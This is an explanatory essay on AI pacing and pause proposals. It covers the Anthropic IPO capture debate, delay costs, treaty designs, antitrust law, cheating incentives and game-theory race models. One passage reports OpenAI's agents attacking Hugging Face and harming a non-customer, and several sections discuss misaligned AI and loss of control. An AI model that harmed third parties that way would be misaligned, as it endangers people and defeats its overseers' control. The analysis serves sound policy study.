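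Critics point to Anthropic's stock market listing as evidence of those motives. Amodei published his essay in September, and the company went public in November. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Each of the seven founders made about $280 million by selling shares and kept a stake worth about $23 billion at the first day's closing price, as Bond reported in *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading* (2026). Some investors were already worried that makers of cheaper open-source tools would take Anthropic's customers, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Rules that hindered those competitors would therefore greatly benefit Anthropic's shareholders.

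That gives Anthropic a motive, but there is also considerable evidence against the suspicion. Alberto rejects the theory that Amodei's essay was marketing for the listing, partly because Amodei was asking for regulation long before he could influence it. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and, as The New Indian Express remarks, a company doesn't usually capture a government that is punishing it. Altman, who faces the same suspicion, said in September that he would put off OpenAI's listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

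The listing also gives Anthropic reasons to go faster. The company has committed to spend some $900 billion on computing power and data centres, and legal experts told NPR that a public company may find it harder to delay a risky model if the delay would hurt its share price. An independent trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, but the seven founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described how founders and employees might ally against the trust in a dispute over delaying a model for a couple of months. The safety campaigners who protested on the day of the listing were worried that such pressures would keep Anthropic from slowing down. Sacks's objection is that Anthropic wants to slow everybody else down.

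Whether limits would shut out challengers depends on how they work. A waiting period that applied only to models more capable than any now in use would hold back the leaders and let followers catch up, which is the result that makes people fear a slowdown. Limits could both shut out American challengers and let Chinese rivals catch up if they bound every American company and no Chinese one. But the capture argument is then an objection to badly designed rules, and a rule that exempted small developers, or left the testing to an independent body, would answer much of it.

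Trump's version of the argument is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would bankrupt Anthropic, the company isn't seeking them for profit.

People's motives don't determine how dangerous AI is, and those on the other side have motives too. According to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August and blocked a proposal for a self-regulating body, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. Meta and SpaceXAI compete with those laboratories, and Nvidia sells chips to all of them.

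### What waiting costs

If powerful AI cures diseases, people it would have saved will die in every month of delay. Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence makes the most careful version of this argument, which doesn't depend on competition with China.

A rough calculation shows how strong the argument is. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously to the argument, that powerful AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then mean 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. For people now alive, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance that AI kills everybody by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million / 8 billion). If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths at first, the threshold would be 0.075 points.

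The 60 million lives that a year's delay could lose are few compared with the number that people worried about AI fear it could kill. The New Indian Express cites a survey in which the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 15 percent. If that meant everyone's death, a year's delay would have to remove only a twentieth of the risk to be worth it. Counting future generations would make the required reduction much smaller. But losing 60 million lives would be terrible if researchers learned nothing during the pause, and nobody has shown how much they would learn. People who think safety researchers need the next model to study may reasonably expect them to learn little in a year without it.

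The calculation for growth is similar. If AI would make the world economy 10 percent larger, a six-month delay would lose half a year of that gain, or 5 percent of a year's output. With world output above $100 trillion, that is more than $5 trillion. A pause in training would cost less than that, because companies could keep selling their existing models and customers could keep finding uses for them. Trump expects AI to do "more good than bad, but by a lot", and he worries that local opposition to data centres will damage the economy.

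Bostrom concludes that a brief pause late in development is best on many of his assumptions. To rule out any pause, the cost-of-delay argument needs the further premise that the danger is tiny or that a pause would do almost nothing to reduce it.

### Where Zuckerberg and Huang stood in September

On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown but wrote that each laboratory has both a duty and an incentive to go no faster than it safely can, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He said the incentive comes from customers, who won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and from the heavy liability companies face if their models cause harm. As Mathur reported in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026), he said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for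 several months to work on safety and security, without first asking anyone else to do the same.

This explains well why Meta would delay Muse, an agent that sends emails and makes purchases for its users, who would notice quickly if it misbehaved. But it's a poor explanation of the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents harmed a company that wasn't a customer. The New Indian Express makes this objection and adds that liability applies only after the damage is done, and that nobody can insure against a catastrophe. A company that expects a disaster to bankrupt or destroy it has no reason to fear a lawsuit more if the disaster is larger.

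Zuckerberg also said that Meta had committed a significant majority of its compute to serving people rather than "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and that others could do the same. In the AI Futures Project's example of pacing, the government would require the whole industry to do much the same. So Zuckerberg's disagreement with the advocates of pacing is partly about whether companies or the government should decide how compute is used.

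Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else," though he added that companies should never ship unsafe products, according to Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’*. He told CBS News, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, that the world had a "0% chance" of ending in 2030 and that existing laws on product liability and unauthorised entry were enough. CBS News pointed out that Nvidia, then worth $5.3 trillion, makes the chips the industry runs on. Huang replied that Nvidia's success depends on its customers deploying AI safely.

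Yet Huang made an exception for laboratories that feel they are losing control. In August he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026). In mid-September he called the choice between speed and safety a false one, but said a company should pause and reassess if it sensed it was losing control, according to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026). A week later he said that if laboratories insist they can't control their products, "we have to shut the labs down", as Ruberry reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (2026).

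### If China stopped as well

These arguments differ in how much they depend on China refusing to pause. If China agreed to stop and the United States could check that it had, Bessent's prediction that China won't pause would be false, and the argument about handicaps would also fail. The fear of coming second would shrink, though either country might still cheat.

The other two arguments would still apply to a pause that covered every serious developer in the world, because they are about whether a slowdown is desirable. Such a pause would still postpone cures, and a longer one would postpone them further. It would also leave the incumbents with no challenger outside the agreement. Huang's argument would also still apply, because he thinks companies should go fast "irrespective of anyone else."

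Amodei and the administration therefore agree about China and disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is. In a phone call that Huang took on stage at a conference, Trump said that warnings about AI were "a hoax" and that robots were not going to take over the world. Amodei thinks that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year. If the United States doubled its lead, Amodei would have more months to spend on safety, but someone who sees no danger would see no need to use them that way. Evidence about whether companies can control their models would matter more to that person, and by Huang's own reasoning it could move him from opposing any pause to supporting the closure of the laboratories.

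## The case that agreement between rivals could buy years

Bessent and Amodei both assume that China wouldn't slow down. If China slowed down as much as the United States, neither country would have to restart for fear that the other would pass it. People who want an agreement between rivals conclude that a pause has to be short only when one company or country pauses alone.

Anthropic accepted this in principle when it said it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did. A contributor to Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, points out that a market leader was offering to stop developing its most lucrative products. The offer depends on a way to check that rivals have slowed down, which doesn't exist yet, so Anthropic hasn't had to give anything up so far.

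### How the time grows with political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts responses to misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, by how much political will they need. Ryan Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. The less will there is, the less time his plans allow:

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation. Governments and companies would have about ten years to invest heavily in safety while AI became more capable slowly and under control.
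- Plan B needs only the US government, which would secure one to three years of lead time for safety work.
- Plan C needs only the leading company, which would use its own lead of two to nine months. That is so little time that the company would aim to hand the work over to AI systems quickly, even if the handover was "janky".
- Plan D applies when the company's leaders hardly care. A small team inside the company would reduce the risk as well as it could with a little compute.

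Plan A allows at least thirteen times as long as Plan C, and sixty times as long if the leading company is only two months ahead.

Plan B would be hard to carry out with the current American lead. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months and Amodei puts it at six to twelve, so the United States could hardly reach even the bottom of Greenblatt's range. The government would first have to widen the lead, which Amodei wants export controls to do. If Anthropic is right that the lead could grow to 12 to 24 months, Plan B becomes possible, but with little or no time to spare if the safety work takes three years.

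Plan A doesn't need a wider lead, because the rival has agreed to slow down as well. Its ten years are a planning assumption, not a forecast of how long governments would cooperate. A pause could last as long as the parties kept to the agreement, or until they thought they had learned enough to continue.

Some people are already preparing for the case where nobody reaches an agreement. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft of an alignment roadmap that sets out what a responsible company should work on under Plan C.

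### An agreement that lasts until AI is safe

The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned about human extinction from AI, has drafted the most ambitious recent proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would restrict the scale of AI training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could still use today's safe AI applications.

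The restriction on research matters more the longer the agreement lasts. If governments limited only the compute used to train a model, researchers would keep finding methods that get more capability out of the same compute, so a limit that was safe in the first year might allow a dangerous model in the fifth. Banning that research would keep the limit effective for longer, but the ban would be harder to enforce because research needs far less equipment than a large training run.

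The MIRI team wants the halt to last until AI development can proceed without the risks of extinction, misuse and geopolitical instability, which could take decades. A halt on these terms wouldn't end before the problem is solved. But the parties could disagree about whether it had been solved, and a government that badly wanted to restart would have a motive to conclude that it had been. The MIRI team acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

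*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows some principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both treaties have lasted for decades, yet a member can leave either on about three months' notice. An AI treaty with the same clause would guarantee a pause of only about three months. It would last for years only if every important member kept preferring the treaty to a renewed race. Most members of the two older treaties have stayed, although North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

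The parties could instead agree on an end date, as the United States and China do in the scenario where they freeze development from 2035 to 2040. An end date is easier to negotiate than a definition of safety, but it arrives whether or not the research has succeeded. It also gives each party a reason to prepare for the restart. If the compute available for training doubled only every two years during a five-year freeze, each country would restart with almost six times as much as it had before. Capabilities might then advance very quickly, and the parties would lose some of the time they had gained. A long freeze may therefore need limits on accumulating chips as well as on training.

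### Starting before China has agreed

The AI Futures Project's pacing plan does not require agreement from other countries, because the US government would impose it only on American companies. But China would have made no commitment to slow down, so the American lead would still limit how long the plan could last.

Lifland wants to use the time a national pause allows to negotiate an international one. If China would need about a year to catch up, as his group guesses, the negotiators would have about a year at most, and less if the United States insisted on keeping part of its lead. That is a short time to negotiate an arms control agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969 and signed their first agreements in May 1972. The two countries and Britain settled the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks in July 1963,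 but they had already been discussing a test ban for about five years.

The history suggests that governments should do most of the preparation before anyone pauses, and employees of the AI companies asked for this in July. The signers of their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). They asked for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (SmarterX, *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*).

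The statement names no parties to an agreement, sets no limits and gives no length for a pause, so it was easy to sign and commits signers such as Amodei and Pachocki to very little. But it is significant that senior people at all of these companies, which compete for the same customers and researchers, want the tools for slowing down together to exist. The request covers only automated AI development, the part of the race that the signers fear could speed up most.

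Some signers wanted more than tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down, Axios reported. After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman gave a different reason for pacing, which was to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". A pause of a few months at each new level could be enough for much of that hardening, such as repairing software before attackers can exploit it. If researchers need many years to learn how to control superintelligence, as Lifland thinks, an agreement would have to last much longer.

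Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body able to slow development. A permanent body could lengthen or shorten a slowdown as researchers learned more, whereas treaty negotiators have to guess the right length in advance. But governments would find such a body hard to accept. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model, can inspect nuclear sites but cannot force a country to stop. It can refer a violation to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. A body that could slow either country against its will would need much more power than the agency has.

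### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposed a plan in September that starts with a single company and ends with agreements between governments.

In Amodei's first step, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. The step doesn't itself slow any company down, but it makes a slowdown easier to agree on, because a company can then show its competitors that it has kept a promise to slow down.

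In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thinks a law would work best, because it would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate. But The Indian Express quotes him as saying that laws take time and AI is advancing very quickly, so companies should also set voluntary standards in the meantime. In November he outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development.

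The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei welcomes the hotline the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit what either country can build. According to The New Indian Express, his September essay describes four levels of agreement, which start with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and rise through a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to a full pause.

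The ban on bioweapons should be the easiest level to reach, since neither government wants terrorists to have them and neither would have to slow down its companies. Because the companies would not slow down, the ban would gain no time. The speed limit would gain some, and Amodei models it on SALT. In the 1972 Interim Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years while they negotiated something more lasting, and both kept to the limits after it expired. But the agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both kept adding warheads. A limit on one ingredient of AI progress could fail in a similar way, and Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable".

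A full pause would buy the most time, but TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei called an agreement between governments to pause "unlikely". He also thinks a pause is undesirable, so he includes it in his plan only as a distant possibility and concentrates on steps that leave most development running.

His own hopes for the plan may still depend on the third step. If Chinese developers stay at full speed, the present American lead is probably too short to give him the extra year or two he wants. An agreement with China on even a modest speed limit would help. If Chinese developers slowed to three quarters of their normal speed and American companies to half, a nine-month American lead would last 36 months, and American companies would end that period 18 months behind where they would have been at full speed.

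The oldest proposal in the table below is the coordinated pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett wrote in 2023 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Britain. They set no overall length because each pause would end when developers had dealt with the danger that caused it.

| Proposal | Parties | What it limits | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
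| Alaga and Schuett's scheme (2023) | Frontier developers | Work related to a model that failed a safety test | Different each time | The developers reach agreed safety thresholds |
| MIRI's draft agreement | A coalition led by the United States and China | Large training runs and dangerous research | Potentially decades | Development can proceed safely |
| AI Futures Project's pacing plan | The United States | Compute for capability work, or the use of new models in AI research | About as long as the lead allows, unless China joins | A government decision |
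| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | The United States and foreign partners | Nothing yet | No length | Nothing to end |
| Amodei's second step | Companies in democratic countries | Rate of unchecked progress | About as long as the lead over China allows | The lead runs down |
| Amodei's third step | Democratic and authoritarian governments | From AI-assisted bioweapons to all frontier development | Could outlast the lead | The parties' decision, or a breach |

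### Antitrust law

American companies can't simply meet and agree to go slower. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the most obvious kinds, such as competitors fixing prices or limiting output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that people could characterise an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output or a slowing of innovation. Executives can go to prison for price-fixing and similar agreements, and private parties can sue for three times their losses.

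The companies' good intentions might not protect them in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the defence that competition itself endangered the public, calling it a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI companies that agreed to slow down would probably offer much the same defence, arguing that racing makes AI unsafe.

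Existing antitrust exemptions don't help much. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that register a joint venture can reduce the damages they would owe. Holland & Knight says this gives only partial protection. The law is better suited to joint research than to agreements to limit research.

Companies have also had little official guidance. In December 2024 the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. In March Lawfare argued that AI companies fear antitrust scrutiny even when their cooperation is really about safety. The fear may be exaggerated, but it can still stop companies from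 talking to each other.

Without an antitrust exemption, a company may still slow down on its own, even if it hopes that others will follow, and it may let evaluators in and publish what they find. Competitors may also jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them down, because the courts protect joint lobbying. But they take a serious legal risk if they agree among themselves on how many months to wait.

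Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting the government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions" for antitrust reasons. Informal encouragement from officials would not be enough. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to prosecute them, but private parties could still sue, which is the reason for the waiver request.

Accounts differ about how broad the waiver would be. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that it would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow waiver for safety measures. If companies agreed only on a safety test, each could still go as fast as it liked once its models passed. Only an agreement about pace would reliably delay the whole group,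 but it would also look most like a cartel.

PYMNTS reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worry that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest companies. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same charge and adds that people close to Anthropic have ties to METR, the kind of evaluator Amodei favours.

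The worry about competition is reasonable, so a good waiver would cover only the pace of frontier development and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. The government would approve and publish the limits, and the waiver would expire unless Congress renewed it. Even with these conditions, the companies would keep some of their gain, because any effective slowdown protects whichever member of the agreement is ahead from those catching up.

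A waiver also might not arrive sooner than regulation. Amodei wants voluntary coordination partly because legislation is slow, but only Congress can create a new exemption that also stops private lawsuits. If Congress has to act anyway, it could limit the pace directly, which would cover unwilling companies and make a private agreement unnecessary. The Defense Production Act might be faster, because it already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under certain government-sponsored agreements for national defence. But officials would have to decide that slowing down served national defence, and Trump believes the opposite.

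Antitrust law matters mainly for Amodei's second step. A treaty between governments would raise no antitrust problem if each country passed a law to carry it out, because companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with each other.

### The incentive to cheat

Critics of an agreement expect the parties to break it, because each side would do best by secretly continuing while the other stopped. A longer pause also gives a cheater more time to pull ahead, so agreements to pause for longer may be more tempting to break. Anyone who agrees with Bessent that nothing else would matter if China won has little reason to expect the threat of sanctions to deter either country.

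Advocates answer that cheating helps only if it stays hidden for long enough, because the other side can restart when it finds out. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries agree to stop. China then cheats, but it has to hide the work and use fewer chips, so it moves at a quarter of its normal speed and gains three months of progress a year. If American intelligence agencies discover this after a year, the United States is still four months ahead and can restart. China would have to cheat undetected for 28 months to draw level. On these numbers, inspectors would need to catch a violation well within two years, but not immediately. Whether they could is a technical question. If they couldn't, China would be almost two years ahead by the end of a ten-year pause.

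The same calculation is worse for China. If the United States cheated at the same speed, its lead after a year would be ten months instead of seven, and China would have no lead to fall back on when it found out. The country that is behind therefore needs stronger assurances than the country that is ahead. An American lead makes the United States better able to risk signing first, although Americans usually worry about whether they could trust China.

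Governments could also keep the gain from cheating small by starting with a modest speed limit, which Amodei's levels allow. If each country goes at half speed, a cheater that returns to full speed gains half a month on its rival every month, compared with a full month under a complete pause, and a rival that notices can speed up as well. Starting this way could also let each side learn how well it can monitor the other before agreeing to stop altogether.

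An agreement could also be worthwhile even if it eventually failed. If two countries stopped for three years and then one withdrew openly, they would still have gained three years, which is longer than any current estimate of the American lead. They would have gained less if they had spent those years stockpiling chips for the restart. Withdrawing in secret would be much more dangerous, because the honest country would lose its lead while believing it was safe.

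## What models of races say about when rivals stop

Critics who expect both sides to cheat on a pause believe that each would do better by continuing, whatever the other did. Economists and philosophers have tested that belief with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They list each side's choices, assign a number to how much each side values each combination, and look for stable combinations, in which neither side would gain by changing only its own choice.

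### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, models a race that exactly one of two countries will win. Each country either develops AI at a careful baseline speed or accelerates by neglecting safety. The winner receives A and the loser receives a smaller amount, B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war. If both make the same choice, they have equal chances of winning, but a careful country has a lower chance, x, against one that accelerates.

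Suppose A is 10, B is 2, x is 25 percent and c is 1. If both countries are careful, each expects 6, the average of 10 and 2. If only the United States accelerates, it has a 75 percent chance of 10 and a 25 percent chance of 2, so it expects 8, or 7 after the cost. China expects 3. If both accelerate, their chances are equal again, but the cost lowers what each expects to 5. Each cell gives the American payoff first, then the Chinese one.

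| c = 1 | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If China is careful, the United States gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by being careful. If China accelerates, the United States gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by being careful. China faces the same payoffs, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both were careful.

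Now suppose both governments come to think that losing control of AI would be worse than they had believed, so c rises to 3 and everything else stays the same.

| c = 3 | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US accelerates** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If China is careful, the United States now prefers to be careful too (a payoff of 6 against 5). But if China accelerates, the United States still prefers to accelerate (3 against 1). Mutual care and mutual acceleration are both stable. Game theorists call this game a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone.

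Whatever the rival does, accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 here. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2 and a stag hunt if c is above 2.

In a stag hunt, a country's best choice depends on how far it trusts its rival. Being careful avoids the harm c only if the rival is careful too, because otherwise both countries suffer it. A country that thinks its rival will be careful with probability q should therefore be careful if q × c is more than 2. If c is 3, it must be more than two-thirds sure of its rival, and if c is 10, more than 20 percent sure. But a country that is certain its rival is accelerating will accelerate however large c is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region" in which players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge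 that their own result might change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, since a country could then make itself safer by holding back alone.

In RAND's game, careful countries still build the technology. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, considers a complete stop instead. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it and keeps control gains W, and its rival loses L. With probability q the builder loses control and both sides are doomed, each losing D. If the rival has stopped, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD, so stopping is better when q is more than W / (W + D). If D is nine times W, q must be above 10 percent. If D equals W, q must be above 50 percent. The writer Hunter Ash, whom the essay quotes, thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", which would be true only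 if D were no larger than W.

L, the harm from losing the race, does not appear in that formula because a country can't lose to a rival that has stopped. Fear of losing therefore can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise how sure a country must be that its rival will stop. Suppose the chance of doom is 20 percent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should stop if it is 44 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it must be 71 percent sure.

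A commenter on the essay raises a good objection that leaders may value winning far more than the essay allows. Someone who expects to die of old age, and who thinks superintelligence would prevent it, may value victory about as much as he fears doom. The chance of doom required for him to stop then goes back up towards 50 percent.

There is some evidence that the heads of AI companies see their own race as a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, cite an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so", and Amodei said, "I would prefer that." Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states are in a stag hunt too. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it raises the risks of war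 between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, so states that care about survival should prefer to cooperate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

These arguments show that the leaders should be in a stag hunt if they hold certain beliefs. The payoffs in a game are the ones the players perceive, so a president who thinks the danger is a hoax has a c close to zero. For him the race is a prisoner's dilemma, even if the danger is real.

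### More teams and more knowledge

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team choose how many precautions to skip, whereas the countries in RAND's model choose between only two speeds. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and it picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

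Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that skips a few precautions is a little more likely to win. It also makes its AI a little more dangerous, but this only matters if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams. As the number of teams grows, each one loses less by skipping precautions but gains just as much. Each team therefore chooses a safety level of s = μ / (en), or full safety if that is more than 1.

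The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with the maximum enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak will skip precautions to have a chance of winning, whereas a team that doesn't know its own capability has no such reason. If everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to be safe enough that the second team would not gain by skipping precautions to overtake it. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. With maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.1 ahead takes only a tenth of the possible precautions and has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster,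 while one that is ahead by 1 or more takes all of them. This supports Anthropic's fear that closely matched laboratories would test their models less.

Adding teams sometimes lowers the chance of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 4, the chance falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins in a larger field. Lower enmity always reduces the chance of disaster. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, it is 60 percent when enmity is 1 and 20 percent when enmity is 0.5.

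In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team cannot watch a rival slow down and then slow down in return, so their result about knowledge may not apply to a pause that rivals can observe. They also assume that a disaster is never worse than a win by a team's worst enemy. This is close to Bessent's view of China, and it makes racing look better than it does to someone who fears extinction.

### Roussel's four regimes

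Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a disaster to be much worse than losing. Their paper is a preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 pause letter. It contains the model that The New Indian Express used to criticise Amodei and the Trump administration. Two states each either pause or race for superintelligence. Racing makes a state faster, but gives it a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins, a figure the authors base on surveys of experts. The outcome depends on four quantities:

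- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, W, which is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if losing safely is as good as winning;
- the cost of losing control, C, in units of what a safe win is worth;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which determines how much a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chance of winning.

Each state has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, it pauses if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races. If p is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, s is 0.85 and B is (1 − s)/σ, the lower threshold is

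W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × p − 1

and the higher one is

sW / (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × p − 1.

The constant e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The frontrunner and the laggard have different values of p and therefore different thresholds, which together produce four regimes. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race. Trust is a stag hunt, where it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses even though the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is that both pause.

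The table shows the values of C that produce each regime when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1).

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

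When W is 1, a safe loss is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1. A C of 1.6 therefore means that the drop from a safe loss to losing control is 1.6 times as large as the gain from a safe loss to a safe win. Anyone who thinks that losing control could mean extinction would probably set C far higher.

Roussel and colleagues describe Preemption as dominant when the two states are nearly level. With these values, though, a modest lead makes the race harder to stop, because a trailing state that would probably lose a careful race has more to gain from a reckless one. The leading state feels safe enough to pause alone only when its lead is large.

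Lowering the winner's advantage, W, makes an agreement easier. If the states are level and W falls from 1 to 0.7, the cost at which mutual pausing becomes stable drops from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect, because a state gains less from racing if speed has little effect on who wins.

### Would fewer chips make a laggard stop?

A columnist in The New Indian Express concluded from Roussel and colleagues' preprint that a laggard in Subversion stops racing once it fears catastrophe enough, and that depriving it of chips won't make it stop. If so, the export controls in Amodei's plan are the wrong tool. Roussel and colleagues don't make this claim. They use the same value of C for both states and leave differing beliefs for future work.

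Their formulas mostly support it, however. When the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning, the laggard stops racing once C is above 3.6. Taking away some of the laggard's chips would widen the gap and raise that threshold. With a C of 3.8, the laggard pauses when the frontrunner's chance is 88 percent, but races when it is 95 percent. Export controls could therefore turn a mutual pause into a race, because a state that is far behind has little chance of winning unless it races.

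But a chip shortage still matters, because it makes the laggard's racing less dangerous even though it doesn't get the laggard to stop. If the frontrunner pauses, a laggard with a 12 percent chance in an even contest wins 38 percent of the time by racing, and the world runs a 5.7 percent risk of losing control. If a chip shortage cuts that 12 percent chance to 5 percent, the laggard wins only 19 percent of the time by racing, and the risk falls to 2.9 percent.

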